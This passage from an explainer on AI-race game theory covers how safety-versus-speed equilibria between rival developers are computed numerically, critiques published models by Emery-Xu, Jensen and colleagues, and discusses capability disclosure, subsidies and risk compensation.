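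The best case for the dilemma starts from that possibility. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement would be unstable because a state could break out too easily and a lead of months might be decisive. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is not a useful model because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If the first sign of cheating is a finished system that nobody can resist, the threat to race in reply is worthless, and the firms are again playing the game in the table above.

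Even then, racing is the best reply to a pause only if q is below the threshold, so the argument also needs a low enough probability of catastrophe or a large enough prize. One commenter on the post points out that a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent their own death from ageing may put a very high value on winning. Each side also acts on its own estimate of q. If one government puts q at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent, with D nine times W for both, the first will race whatever the second does. The second would have paused if the first had, but because the first is certain to race, the second's best reply is to race too.

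## How equilibria are computed

A few lines of algebra solve the basic game without luck, but they are usually not enough once luck is added. Researchers then compute the equilibrium numerically, for one set of parameter values at a time. The example here is a race from the earlier discussion of luck, in which both capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by Δ = 0.2, enmity (η) is 0.9 and decisiveness (m) is 5.

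### Why the algebra gets stuck

If P is the leader's chance of winning, the two first-order conditions are

1 = m(1 − P)(s_leader − (1 − η)s_laggard)

1 = mP(s_laggard − (1 − η)s_leader)

P depends on both safety efforts through the exponential in the logistic formula. Each effort therefore appears both inside and outside an exponential, and ordinary algebra can't isolate it. A special function called Lambert W can. W(z) is the number w for which w·e^w = z, and it gives the leader's best response to any effort by the laggard:

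s_leader = (1 − η)s_laggard + [1 + W(e^(m(Δ + η·s_laggard) − 1))] / m

If this exceeds 1, the leader chooses 1. The laggard's best response has the same form, with the efforts swapped and Δ replaced by −Δ.

Emery and colleagues also use Lambert W to write each team's effort in terms of the other's. An equilibrium must satisfy both equations, but substituting one into the other puts one W inside another, and the result can't be solved by hand. The model by Jensen and colleagues is even harder to solve because each team chooses two amounts of computing power, one for safety and one for performance, and the cost of safety can depend on performance. Jensen and colleagues also solve their model by computer.

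### Repeated best responses

The simplest method is to guess both players' efforts, replace each with the best response to the other, and repeat. A damped version moves each effort only part of the way towards the best response each time.

```
s_leader, s_laggard = 1, 1        # starting guess
d = 0.5                           # 1 = full step, less = damped

repeat:
    b_leader  = best response to s_laggard
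    b_laggard = best response to s_leader
    error = larger of |b_leader - s_leader|, |b_laggard - s_laggard|
    s_leader  = (1 - d) * s_leader  + d * b_leader
    s_laggard = (1 - d) * s_laggard + d * b_laggard
until error < 0.0001
```

The stopping rule compares each effort with its best response. Checking only whether the efforts had stopped moving could end the computation too early under heavy damping, which makes every step small even far from equilibrium.

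Starting from full safety, the example goes as follows.

| Round | Leader, full steps | Laggard, full steps | Leader, half steps | Laggard, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Both runs are converging to efforts of 0.523 and 0.393. At these values, P is 0.587 and the disaster risk is 1 − 0.587 × 0.523 − 0.413 × 0.393, or about 0.53.

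Damping only slows convergence here, because each team's best response rises with its rival's effort, so the efforts approach the equilibrium from one side. Damping helps when the responses overshoot. Suppose in another game each player's best response is 0.9 minus 0.8 times the rival's choice, so the equilibrium is 0.5. Starting from zero, full steps give 0.90, 0.18, 0.76 and 0.30, while half steps give 0.45 and then 0.495.

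With any positive enmity and finite m, the race has exactly one equilibrium, and repeated best responses always reach it. Most race models lack this guarantee. It holds here because the slope of each team's best response to the other's effort is below 1 everywhere, so two runs from different starting points get closer together each round. The leader's slope is 1 − η(1 − P), or about 0.63 near the equilibrium, and the laggard's is about 0.47.

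### Root-finding on the first-order conditions

A root-finder searches directly for efforts that satisfy both first-order conditions. General-purpose routines such as Newton's method adjust both efforts together, using the slopes of the equations to calculate the next estimate.

This race allows a shortcut. For any assumed P, the two conditions are ordinary linear equations in the two efforts. Solving them and putting the efforts back into the logistic formula leaves a single equation in P:

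ln(P/(1 − P)) = mΔ − [1/(1 − P) − 1/P] / (2 − η)

The left side rises with P and the right side falls, so they cross once. At P = 0.5 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. At P = 0.6 they are 0.41 and 0.24, so the crossing lies in between. Bisection tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. The range narrows to 0.55–0.60, then 0.575–0.60, then 0.575–0.5875, and eventually converges to 0.587.

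A root-finder can return efforts that no team could choose. If the gap in this race were 1 instead of 0.2, the equations would give the leader a safety effort of 1.07, which is above the maximum of 1. The code has to detect this, set the leader's effort to 1, drop the leader's condition and solve for the laggard's effort alone.

The first-order conditions can also fail to identify a team's best choice. In an extension by Emery and colleagues, both the winner's and the loser's safety affect the disaster risk. For teams below a certain capability, the solution of the first-order condition is then no longer a maximum, and those teams choose full safety instead.

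### Searching a grid

The third method needs no calculus. It allows each team only the efforts 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which makes 101 choices each and 10,201 pairs. The computer calculates both teams' payoffs for every pair and keeps the pairs in which neither team could do better by switching to another effort on the list.

On a grid with steps of 0.1, the example has only one equilibrium, with effort levels of 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 for the laggard. With steps of 0.01 it has two, (0.52, 0.39) and (0.53, 0.40). The second is an artefact of the grid, because each team would gain from cutting its effort by less than 0.01 but not from cutting it by a full step. A finer grid therefore does not always show how many equilibria the original game has.

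The method finds every equilibrium on the grid, even if payoffs are discontinuous, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of teams. Three teams with 101 choices each have about a million combinations, and ten teams have about 10^20.

Equilibria can be hard to compute even when each team has only two choices. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model a race in which each team either publishes its AI model or keeps it closed. Publishing brings a team help from outside developers but also helps its rivals, and each team wants the largest possible lead over its best competitor. Which competitor is best can change with who publishes, so each team's best choice depends on what the others choose, and thirty teams have over a billion possible combinations of choices.

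Mladenovic and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium in which at least one team publishes is NP-hard, which means that the running time of every known method grows explosively in the worst case. For small races, they write the question as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and solve it with existing software. If teams can publish part of a model, an equilibrium always exists, and they can compute one in a similar way.

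### Checking that neither team gains by deviating

Whichever method produced the answer, the code then checks that it is a Nash equilibrium by holding the rival's effort fixed and testing whether any of a range of other effort levels would give a player a higher payoff. In the example, the equilibrium payoffs are 0.323 for the leader and 0.193 for the laggard.

| Effort tried | Leader's payoff (laggard stays at 0.393) | Laggard's payoff (leader stays at 0.523) |
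|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.251 | 0.183 |
| 0.4 | 0.301 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.183 |
| 0.6 | 0.315 | 0.162 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.083 |

No alternative effort gives a higher payoff than the equilibrium effort. The first-order condition shows that the payoff in this game always rises to a single peak and then falls as effort increases, so no effort between those tried can do better.

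Payoffs are nearly flat around the peak, so the laggard gets almost the same payoff at an effort of 0.4 as at 0.393. A solver that stopped as soon as neither team could gain more than 0.001 would accept efforts that were wrong by about 0.03. That tolerance is adequate for checking that neither team has much to gain by changing its effort, but calculating disaster risk requires a tighter one because the risk depends on the efforts themselves.

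The code can also be tested against known special cases. When Δ is zero, it should return the 2/(ηm) derived earlier for level teams, which is 0.44 here. As m grows, the efforts should approach the certain-winner solution of 0.22 and 0.02.

### Hidden capabilities and average risk

With private information, the unknown is a whole rule, s(x), instead of two numbers. The computer has to represent it by the efforts at a limited number of capability levels. Repeated best responses then work like this:

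1. Guess an effort for every level.
2. For each level, average the team's payoff over all the rivals it might face, assuming that they follow the guessed rule, and find the effort with the highest average.
3. Replace the guess with these efforts and repeat until the rule stops changing.

Suppose there are only two levels, 0.2 apart and equally likely, with η and m as before. The rule settles at an effort of 0.51 for the stronger type and 0.41 for the weaker. The stronger type has to choose one effort because it doesn't know its rival's type. If it did, it would choose 0.52 against a weak rival and 0.44 against an equally strong one.

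For capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ, the code might use 50 levels and interpolate between them. It then repeats the calculation with 100 levels to check whether the answer changes.

Emery and colleagues instead turn the first-order condition into a differential equation, which links a team's effort to how fast effort changes with capability, and solve it upwards from the lowest capability. This requires a starting value, so they set effort there to zero. They concede in a footnote that a team with the lowest capability would gain by choosing more effort, so this isn't strictly an equilibrium, but argue that any single capability has zero probability. Solving for the effort rule directly from the payoffs would avoid the assumption and provide a check on their private-information formula, which gives the wrong answer for nearly equal teams.

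After finding the efforts, the code has to average the disaster risk over capabilities. With public information, it can solve the race at many values of the capability gap Δ and weight each risk by the probability of that gap. In the two-level example, half of all pairs have equal capabilities, with a risk of 0.556, and half are 0.2 apart, with a risk of 0.531, so the average is 0.543. For uniformly distributed capabilities, the weights come from the density 2(µ − Δ)/µ² and the sum becomes an integral.

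Random sampling estimates the same average risk by drawing many pairs of teams and averaging their risks. If the risk varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 10,000 draws give an average with a standard error of 0.002. Halving that error takes four times as many draws. Integration is faster and more accurate for two teams, but sampling becomes attractive with many teams or several hidden characteristics, because a grid over all of them would be enormous.

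### Two published solvers

In their appendix, Jensen and colleagues describe a solver that uses repeated best responses without damping. For each team in each round, it holds the other teams' spending at the previous round's values and finds the safety and performance spending that maximises that team's payoff. It stops when the spending changes by less than an error threshold. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the process may never settle, but report that it works well in practice. The code is public.

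Emery-Xu and colleagues used a modified version of code by Müller and others (2021), cited as "Baseline web app", for their public-information results. The code came from Modeling Cooperation, a research group that builds software for exploring such models. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a later app for a related model of why companies' AI systems might stay just as risky after a breakthrough in safety.

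The formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues' paper for the average risk under public information seems to contain an error. It sets the leader's probability of winning to F(x), its chance against a randomly drawn rival. When both capabilities are known, the correct probability is P, its chance against the actual rival. With µ = 1.44 and m = 5, a leader at the top of the range has an F(x) of about 0.9, but its P against a rival 0.2 behind is 0.59. If the code uses the same weights, it understates how often the laggard wins in such pairs. The results can be recomputed independently with the one-equation method above.

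### How solvers go wrong

A simple version of the model by Jensen and colleagues shows several problems at once. It appears in *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an essay on the website of the solver's developer. Two managers buy safety s and performance p at a price r per unit. Each manager's system avoids disaster with probability s/(1 + s), independently of the other's, and if both do, the managers split a prize of 1 in proportion to performance. With no further cost from a disaster, the first manager's payoff is

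[s₁/(1 + s₁)] · [s₂/(1 + s₂)] · [p₁/(p₁ + p₂)] − r(s₁ + p₁)

The essay plots solutions across a range of prices. At r = 1/27, the first-order conditions have two solutions in which both managers choose the same amounts:

| Safety | Performance | Each manager's payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 0.098 | 0.054 | −0.0016 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The middle row satisfies the first-order conditions but is not an equilibrium, because either manager would do better by spending nothing. A root-finder without a deviation check could wrongly report it as an equilibrium.

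The last row is an equilibrium that the first-order conditions miss. If one manager spends nothing on safety, disaster is certain, so the other has nothing to gain from spending. A solver that starts with both managers spending nothing will stop there immediately. One that starts with high spending may find the equilibrium in the first row, with nothing in its output to show that the other exists.

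Even a search for a best response can fail. Against a rival who chooses 2 and 3, spending nothing is a local optimum, because small amounts of safety and performance cost more than they return. A hill-climbing routine that starts at zero will stay there, although choosing 2 and 3 would give a payoff of 0.037. The usual remedy is to start the search from many points.

Jensen and colleagues say that they rarely encountered multiple equilibria or mixed strategies unless payoffs were discontinuous. One situation they mention is extreme parameter values at which a player might prefer to produce nothing. They consider their model poorly suited to representing this situation. In the simple version, though, the equilibrium with no spending exists at every positive price.

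Jumps appear in the basic game when m becomes infinite, because even the smallest lead then decides the race. In the earlier example with Δ = 0.2 and η = 0.9, suppose the leader wins ties and efforts are restricted to steps of 0.01. If the teams respond in turn, starting with the leader at 1, the laggard undercuts with 0.79, the leader answers with 0.99, the laggard answers with 0.78, and both efforts continue to fall in this way.

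When the leader's safety effort falls to 0.23, the laggard would rather lose than cut its own any further. All losing efforts, from 0.03 to 1, give it the same payoff. If the code picks 0.03, the process stops at an equilibrium. If it picks 1, the leader also returns to 1 and the descent starts again. Whether the solver converges or cycles forever therefore depends on how the code breaks ties.

If a coin decides ties instead, the game with continuous efforts has no equilibrium in which each team picks a single effort. A team that is winning outright could add slightly more safety and still win, and in a tie the leader would gain by cutting safety slightly. Any equilibrium must therefore involve a mixed strategy, in which a team chooses its effort at random with carefully balanced probabilities. Nash's theorem guarantees that every game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium once mixed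 strategies are allowed, so one exists on any grid. Repeated best responses of the kind above can't find a mixed equilibrium, because they track only one effort per team.

A large but finite m is less troublesome, but when the solver starts from full safety, the teams undercut each other by less in each round, so it needs more rounds. The exponentials can also become too large to store, so it is better to program the logistic formula in terms of the performance gap.

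### From one solution to a general claim

For a single set of parameters, a computed equilibrium can be as reliable as an algebraic one. In the example, both sides of the equation for P are continuous, and the side that is larger at 0.586 is smaller at 0.587, so an exact solution must lie between those values. Small changes in η, m or Δ will change the solution slightly, but the calculation at m = 5 doesn't show what happens at m = 50.

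Even testing several values of m can wrongly suggest that the risk always rises with decisiveness. In this race, it does rise across values from 5 to 40, but the earlier table for this gap shows that it is slightly lower again without luck.

Jensen and colleagues start with a hypothesis about a range of parameters, solve the game at a finite set of test points concentrated in the regions they find plausible, and accept the hypothesis as a "claim" if it holds at every point. They describe these claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. Such a claim is more convincing when there is also a reason for it. For example, an essay by the solver's developer reported a rule for when more expensive computing power makes everyone safer, while he or she was still working out the mathematics. The paper later added a short argument about returns to scale.

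The 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues states as a proposition that the race is never riskier when no team knows any capabilities than when all capabilities are public. It supports this with plots for three levels of enmity at one value of µ, and for three values of µ at one level of enmity. The draft concludes that the result is reasonably certain everywhere because it holds at the extremes. That doesn't follow, since the result could hold at both extremes and fail somewhere between them. The plots are evidence for the proposition, which may well be true, but they don't prove it.

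A claim that something can happen needs only one example, so the same draft can use just two computed cases, one at m = 4 and one at m = 7, to show that either private or public information can be the riskier state. The draft gives the enmity in both cases as 0.2. At that level and m = 4, every team with public information would keep full safety, whatever the gap, but the draft reports an average safety of 0.69. The figures presumably come from the enmity of 0.9 used in the accompanying graph, and rerunning the calculation with the printed value will give a different answer.

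## Computed results: hidden and revealed capabilities

In races without luck, whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities depends on their enmity and on how widely capabilities vary. Emery-Xu and colleagues recomputed the comparison for races with luck and concluded that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

### The switch at m = 6

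Their main figure plots disaster risk against decisiveness (m) for µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. At these values, private and public information are almost equally risky without luck, so any difference in the figure comes from luck. When m is close to zero, every team keeps full safety and all three information states are safe. As m rises, private information is the riskiest state until about m = 6, above which public information is the riskiest.

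By Proposition 5, the race is never riskier when no team knows any capabilities than when each team knows only its own. Whether private or public information makes the race riskier depends on m. A team that knows it is weak can tell that cutting corners would rescue a losing position rather than endanger a winning one. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell which it would do, because it has an even chance of being behind.

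The draft by Emery and colleagues describes the region above m = 6 as an information hazard, meaning true information that can cause harm when it spreads. It suggests that AI developers should hide their performance if they come to believe that scaling up known algorithms will be enough to win, but favours openness while the route to winning is still unclear.

### Two effects of disclosure

Disclosing capabilities reduces competition between rivals who learn that they are far apart, because the leader can spend more on safety and still expect to win. But if rivals learn that they are close, they cut safety, because a small cut could decide the race.

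More luck (a lower m) reduces the temptation to cut safety more when level teams know they are level than when each team knows only its own capability. In the first case, cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points at m = 10 and 1.25 points at m = 5, a fall of half. A team that knows only its own capability faces a range of possible rivals, and a small cut makes little difference against most of them. For a team in the middle of the range, the same cut adds about 1.35 points at m = 10 and 1.0 at m = 5, a fall of about a quarter.

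Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a race where µ = 1 and one team's capability is fixed at 0.5. With public information, the winner is least safe when the other team's capability is also 0.5. As luck increases, safety at that point recovers quickly with public information but much more slowly with private information.

The argument explains why the two risks should converge as luck increases, but not why they should cross. In the example, the temptation to cut safety is still larger under public information at m = 5. A small cut can never gain a team more under private information than it would gain a team that knows it is tied, because the logistic curve is steepest at a tie.

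### Does the switch survive a direct calculation?

The published curve for private information relies on the doubtful formula from Proposition 2. The table compares that curve with a direct solution found by repeated best responses, using the same µ and η and six equally likely capability levels. The public column uses the leader's chance against its actual rival.

| Decisiveness m | No information | Private, published formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
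|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 44% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The published formula puts the switch between m = 5 and m = 10, which fits the figure. The direct solution has no switch, and public information is riskier at all three finite values of m. The grid is coarse, with six levels, but it reproduces the public risk at m = 5 to within half a percentage point, so its coarseness is unlikely to explain a gap of nine points.

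At m = 5, the published formula gives a safety effort of 0.79 for a team near the top of the range, while the direct solution gives 0.96.

With less hostile rivals, the order depends on decisiveness, but in the opposite direction. At η = 0.5 without luck, the risk is 36 percent with private information and 31 percent with public information. At m = 5, the direct solution gives about 4 percent with private information and 9 percent with public information. So the order may well depend on m in general, but the advice drawn from this, to disclose when progress is uncertain, could be backwards. Someone should repeat the calculation on a fine grid across many values of µ and η before anyone relies on either version. In every row of the table, no information is safer than private information.

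### When the loser's safety also matters

In the basic game, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this because a team that eventually loses may still run dangerous tests along the way. If team i wins, the probability of avoiding disaster becomes

ŝ_i = γ·s_i + (1 − γ)·s_j

Here γ (gamma) is the winner's weight, between 0.5 and 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the basic game, and at γ = 0.5 both teams matter equally. For AI, Emery and colleagues associate a γ near 1 with a sudden discovery that leaves the other teams with fairly harmless systems. A lower γ fits gradual progress, where the other teams also have powerful systems by the end.

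Lowering γ gives each team a reason to rely on the other's safety work. A team that wins now gets only a fraction γ of the benefit of its own safety effort. The rest of the benefit arrives only if the rival wins, and an enemy's safe victory is worth little. The sacrifice in performance, meanwhile, is as large as before. Without information, Proposition 6 gives

s = min(1, µ[γ + (1 − γ)(1 − η)] / (2η[F(µ) − F(0)]))

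The square bracket in the numerator is the only change from Proposition 1. The same bracket multiplies the 2/(ηm) term for teams that know they are level. With µ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, the disaster risks are as follows.

| Winner's weight γ | No information, m = 5 | No information, m = 10 | Known to be level, m = 5 | Known to be level, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 56% | 78% |
| 0.75 | 23% | 31% | 66% | 83% |
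| 0.5 | 46% | 51% | 76% | 88% |

Keeping teams uninformed about capabilities therefore reduces the risk of disaster much less when both teams can cause one. At m = 5, the risk without information rises from almost zero to nearly one half.

With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the change also makes the weakest teams more careful, which leaves moderately strong teams as the riskiest type. This increases the overall risk, because moderately strong teams are more likely to win than the weakest. Each unit of safety effort is now worth about 0.25 to a team that is almost certain to lose, instead of almost nothing, because it makes the rival's victory safer. At η = 0.9 the same unit is worth only 0.05, so the weakest teams take much less extra care when rivalry is bitter.

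For capabilities drawn at random, Emery-Xu and colleagues computed the risk at m = 5 and m = 10 with the same µ and η. The risk falls steadily as γ rises from 0.5 to 1 in all three information states and at both levels of decisiveness. Free-riding on the rival's safety outweighs any extra care by weak teams. The private-information curves use an extension of the doubtful formula, so their exact heights are uncertain. The 2022 draft also reports that, with public information, the pattern reverses when γ is below 0.5. It sets that range aside because a losing team is unlikely to contribute more risk than the winner.

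The policy lessons drawn from this are not entirely consistent. In their forum summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recommend shifting attention from weak developers to strong ones if losers can cause a disaster, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. In their draft, Emery and colleagues stress that laggards are more willing to cut corners, and suggest that regulation across countries may have to account for this. The first recommendation fits moderate enmity, where weak teams do become careful, while the second seems more relevant at high enmity.

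### How enmity combines with both

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that, with public information and µ = 0.72, the effect of enmity on disaster risk depends on m and γ. When decisiveness is high or the loser matters almost as much as the winner, the risk climbs steeply at low levels of enmity and then flattens near its maximum. The risk is worse when both conditions hold than when only one does.

The formula for level teams shows the same pattern. It gives these disaster risks:

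| Enmity η | m = 5, γ = 1 | m = 5, γ = 0.55 | m = 8, γ = 1 | m = 8, γ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 38% | 50% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 74% | 72% | 83% |

Evenly matched teams start to cut safety once enmity exceeds 2/(m + 2(1 − γ)). This threshold is 0.40 in the first column and 0.22 in the last. In a decisive race where both sides can cause a disaster, a modest reduction in enmity may therefore do little for safety unless enmity was already low.

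### Should developers disclose?

The model fixes who knows what before the race begins, but real developers choose what to reveal, and they may exaggerate, conceal or spy. So even if the doubt about the calculation were resolved, the published switch wouldn't be grounds for advising developers to reveal their capabilities while progress is uncertain.

Strong and weak teams have different interests in disclosure. In the direct solution at m = 5 and η = 0.9, a team in the strongest sixth of the range expects a payoff of 0.73 if all capabilities are private and 0.58 if all are public. A team in the weakest sixth expects 0.12 if they are private and 0.17 if they are public. Strong teams gain from secrecy because a weaker rival doesn't know how close it is to them. A disclosure rule would therefore face opposition from the developers whose capabilities matter most, and voluntary disclosure might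 not produce any public information.

Bluffing can raise or lower the risk. Suppose A and B are level, with m = 5 and η = 0.9. If both know they are level, the risk is 56 percent. If B convinces A that B is 0.6 ahead, A chooses the laggard's effort of 0.35, B chooses its best response of 0.40, and the risk rises to 63 percent. If B instead convinces A that B is 0.6 behind, A raises its effort to 0.76, B chooses 0.64, and the risk falls to 32 percent.

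Pretending to be weak also raises B's payoff, from 0.24 to 0.44, while pretending to be strong lowers it to 0.20. But A can work this out too, so it has reason to distrust any claim of weakness that it can't check. Disclosure in the model's sense requires evidence that a rival would believe, not just an announcement.

With spying, one team knows both teams' capabilities and the other knows only its own, a case that none of the three information states covers. Spies may also obtain technical knowledge that raises their team's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure, espionage, and decisiveness that changes during the race as extensions for future work.

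They also suggest agreements that identify weak laggards and give them a reason not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact must be self-enforcing, meaning that each side prefers to keep it without an outside authority. When the rewards for leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Someone therefore has to know the gap before proposing the deal, but if the rivals turn out to be close, revealing this could start the race that the deal is meant to prevent.

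Emery-Xu and colleagues call their conclusions tentative. They warn readers not to change their views too much because of any single model, including theirs, and ask readers to test their model's assumptions against real races.

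## Computed results: the returns to safety spending

In the basic game, one unit of safety effort always produces one unit of safety, however capable the system is. In Jensen and colleagues' model, players buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and safety can become harder to achieve as performance rises.

### Buying safety and performance

A player that uses X_p units of computing power for performance and X_s units for safety gets

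p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive computing power is for performance and for safety, respectively. Because β and α are exponents, one percent more computing power for performance raises p by about β percent, and one percent more for safety raises s by about α percent. If α is 0.5, a player has to quadruple its safety spending to double s.

The exponent θ measures the safety-performance tradeoff. One percent more performance lowers s by about θ percent, so when θ is positive, stronger systems are harder to make safe. Jensen and colleagues also allow θ to be zero or negative, which might suit self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that wasn't both capable and safe.

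In this model, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so the probability of avoiding one is s/(1 + s), or 80 percent at odds of 4. Odds can take any positive value, so a power law never gives an impossible one. Doubling the odds from 4 to 8 raises the probability of safety only from 80 to 89 percent.

A player's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance. In Jensen and colleagues' main version, every player can independently cause a disaster, so the probability of a safe outcome is the product of the players' separate probabilities of safety. In their alternative, only the winner can cause one, as in the basic game. With two players, each at safety odds of 4 to 1, the disaster risk is 36 percent in the main version and 20 percent in the alternative.

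The prize is 1, a disaster costs each player d, and computing power costs r per unit. Player i can expect

u_i = σ_i·q_i − (1 − σ)·d − r·(X_s + X_p)

Here σ_i is the probability of a safe outcome if player i wins, and σ is the probability of a safe outcome overall.

### When cheaper computing power makes a race safer

Suppose a player multiplies both amounts of computing power by c. Its new odds are

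A·(c·X_s)^α·[B·(c·X_p)^β]^(−θ) = c^(α − θβ)·s

Growth therefore makes the player safer only if α is larger than θβ. Suppose α = β = 0.5 and the player starts at 80 percent safety. At θ = 0.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds of safety by 2^0.25, or about 1.19, which raises safety to 83 percent. At θ = 1.5, it multiplies the odds by 2^−0.25, or about 0.84, which lowers safety to 77 percent.

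This rule explains what Jensen and colleagues found when they varied the price of computing power. If the players are identical, a higher price raises safety only when θ exceeds α/β. The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but the derivation and the computed results both support the version given here.

The scaling rule alone doesn't prove the result, because players who face a new price also change the mix of what they buy. But the first-order conditions for identical players determine how much money each spends on safety (M_s) and on performance (M_p) once s is known. Since X_s = M_s/r and X_p = M_p/r,

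s = A·B^(−θ)·M_s^α·M_p^(−θβ)·r^(θβ − α)

The price appears only in the last factor. At θ = α/β its exponent is zero, so the price has no effect on safety.

The table below gives the disaster risk for two players when either can cause a disaster. It assumes α = β = 0.5 and d = 0.5, with A set so that both players have odds of 9 at full price. The figures come from solving the model's first-order conditions and are not in the paper.

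| Price of computing power | θ = 0.5, both pay this price | θ = 1.5, both pay this price | θ = 1.5, only one pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Half | 17.2% | 20.1% | 19.3% |
| A tenth | 13.5% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| A hundredth | 9.4% | 25.6% | 15.2% |

At θ = 1, the risk stays at 19 percent whatever price both players pay. The effects are fairly small for such large price changes, partly because players with better odds shift money from safety to performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of the paper, Jensen describes the case for more expensive computing power as a reframing of the idea that slowing AI development may improve safety.

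### Subsidising one player

Jensen and colleagues also find that, as long as a disaster harms the players at all, a large enough discount on computing power for one player can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. The favoured player gets so far ahead that its rival can hardly compete. More performance then adds almost nothing to the leader's chance of winning, so it can use its cheap computing power for safety.

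A small discount can increase the risk of disaster. It makes performance cheaper, which lowers safety when θ is high, and it leaves a rival close enough to keep competing. According to Jensen's summary, a slight advantage can be especially bad because the laggard may give up safety to catch up. In the last column of the table, a 50 percent discount raises the risk by 0.3 percentage points. Even a 99 percent discount removes only about a fifth of the risk, so the discount needed to reduce risk substantially can be larger than any government would offer.

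When every player can cause a disaster, the result also appears to require a positive θ. When θ is positive, a rival that gives up on performance becomes safer as a side effect. At θ = 0, the rival's safety depends only on its safety spending, for which it still pays full price. With A = 10, a price of 1 and the table's values for α and d, the rival spends only enough to reduce its own disaster risk to about 30 percent, and no discount for the other player can bring the total risk below that.

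The other assumption is that the prize is fixed, so a player's performance matters only relative to the rival's. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the finding is not strictly true if players also value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner.

The size of the problem depends on how fast the prize grows. Suppose it is proportional to p^v, so that one percent more performance raises it by v percent. The same improvement lowers the odds of safety by θ percent, and therefore the probability of safety by θ/(1 + s) percent. If θ exceeds α/β, safety can't keep up with growth, and a player with almost free computing power and no serious rival expands until the two effects balance:

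v = θ/(1 + s)

The disaster risk is 1/(1 + s), so it approaches v/θ instead of zero. With θ = 1.5 and v = 0.5, this limit is 33 percent. If θ is below α/β, the subsidised player can still make its risk as small as it likes.

Jensen concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. Discounts that depend on conduct, such as passing a safety audit, are probably much better, because a player can't use the money to race without meeting the condition.

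### Risk compensation

A safety breakthrough raises A, so the same computing power gives a lower risk of disaster. If A doubled in the example and neither player changed its spending, the risk would fall from 19 to 10 percent. In equilibrium it falls only to 12.5 percent at θ = 0.5 and 14.6 percent at θ = 1.5, because both players respond by spending less on safety and more on performance. This risk compensation cancels about a quarter of the improvement at θ = 0.5 and half at θ = 1.5.

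The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe (2022), includes cases in which a safety improvement does not reduce risk at all. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* uses the model to explain how AI systems could remain just as risky even after researchers find a way to align many of them with little loss of performance and tell every relevant company and government.

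In the model, a curve gives the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company that kept its performance unchanged would be safer. But the company can also accept more risk to gain performance. Modeling Cooperation note that seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep some of their benefit despite risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when protected, whereas AI companies have rivals to beat and may trade the whole safety improvement for performance.

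In the basic game, for example, two evenly matched teams each choose a safety effort of 0.22 when enmity is 0.9 and decisiveness is 10. Suppose a breakthrough then gives both teams 0.1 of safety without any effort. A team's gain from a small cut depends on its total safety, and further cuts still stop helping it once that total falls to 0.22. Each team therefore cuts its own effort by 0.1. Both go faster, but neither is more likely to win, and the disaster risk stays at 78 percent.

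Once the free safety exceeds 0.22, the teams have no safety effort of their own left to trade for performance, so any further improvement makes them safer. A breakthrough worth 0.5 would cut the risk to 50 percent.

Modeling Cooperation call this limit the performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't turn extra safety into more performance. Careless companies are more likely to be there already, so, surprisingly, a small safety improvement may help most when companies care least about safety. Among moderately careful companies, only large improvements are sure to help. This assumes that the boundary doesn't move. If safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems, risk compensation partly returns.

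In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice, because it requires both a particular contest formula and an improvement that works at every level of performance.

Stafford and colleagues get the same reversal from a different mechanism. In their race between two states, they vary the chance that a state causes a disaster if it deploys the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. With one state ahead and an enmity of 0.3, behaviour changes when this chance is about 17 percent and again at about 20 percent. The overall risks below follow from their parameters, assuming the states play the safest available equilibrium.

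| Risk of deploying the most powerful version | What the states do | Overall disaster risk |
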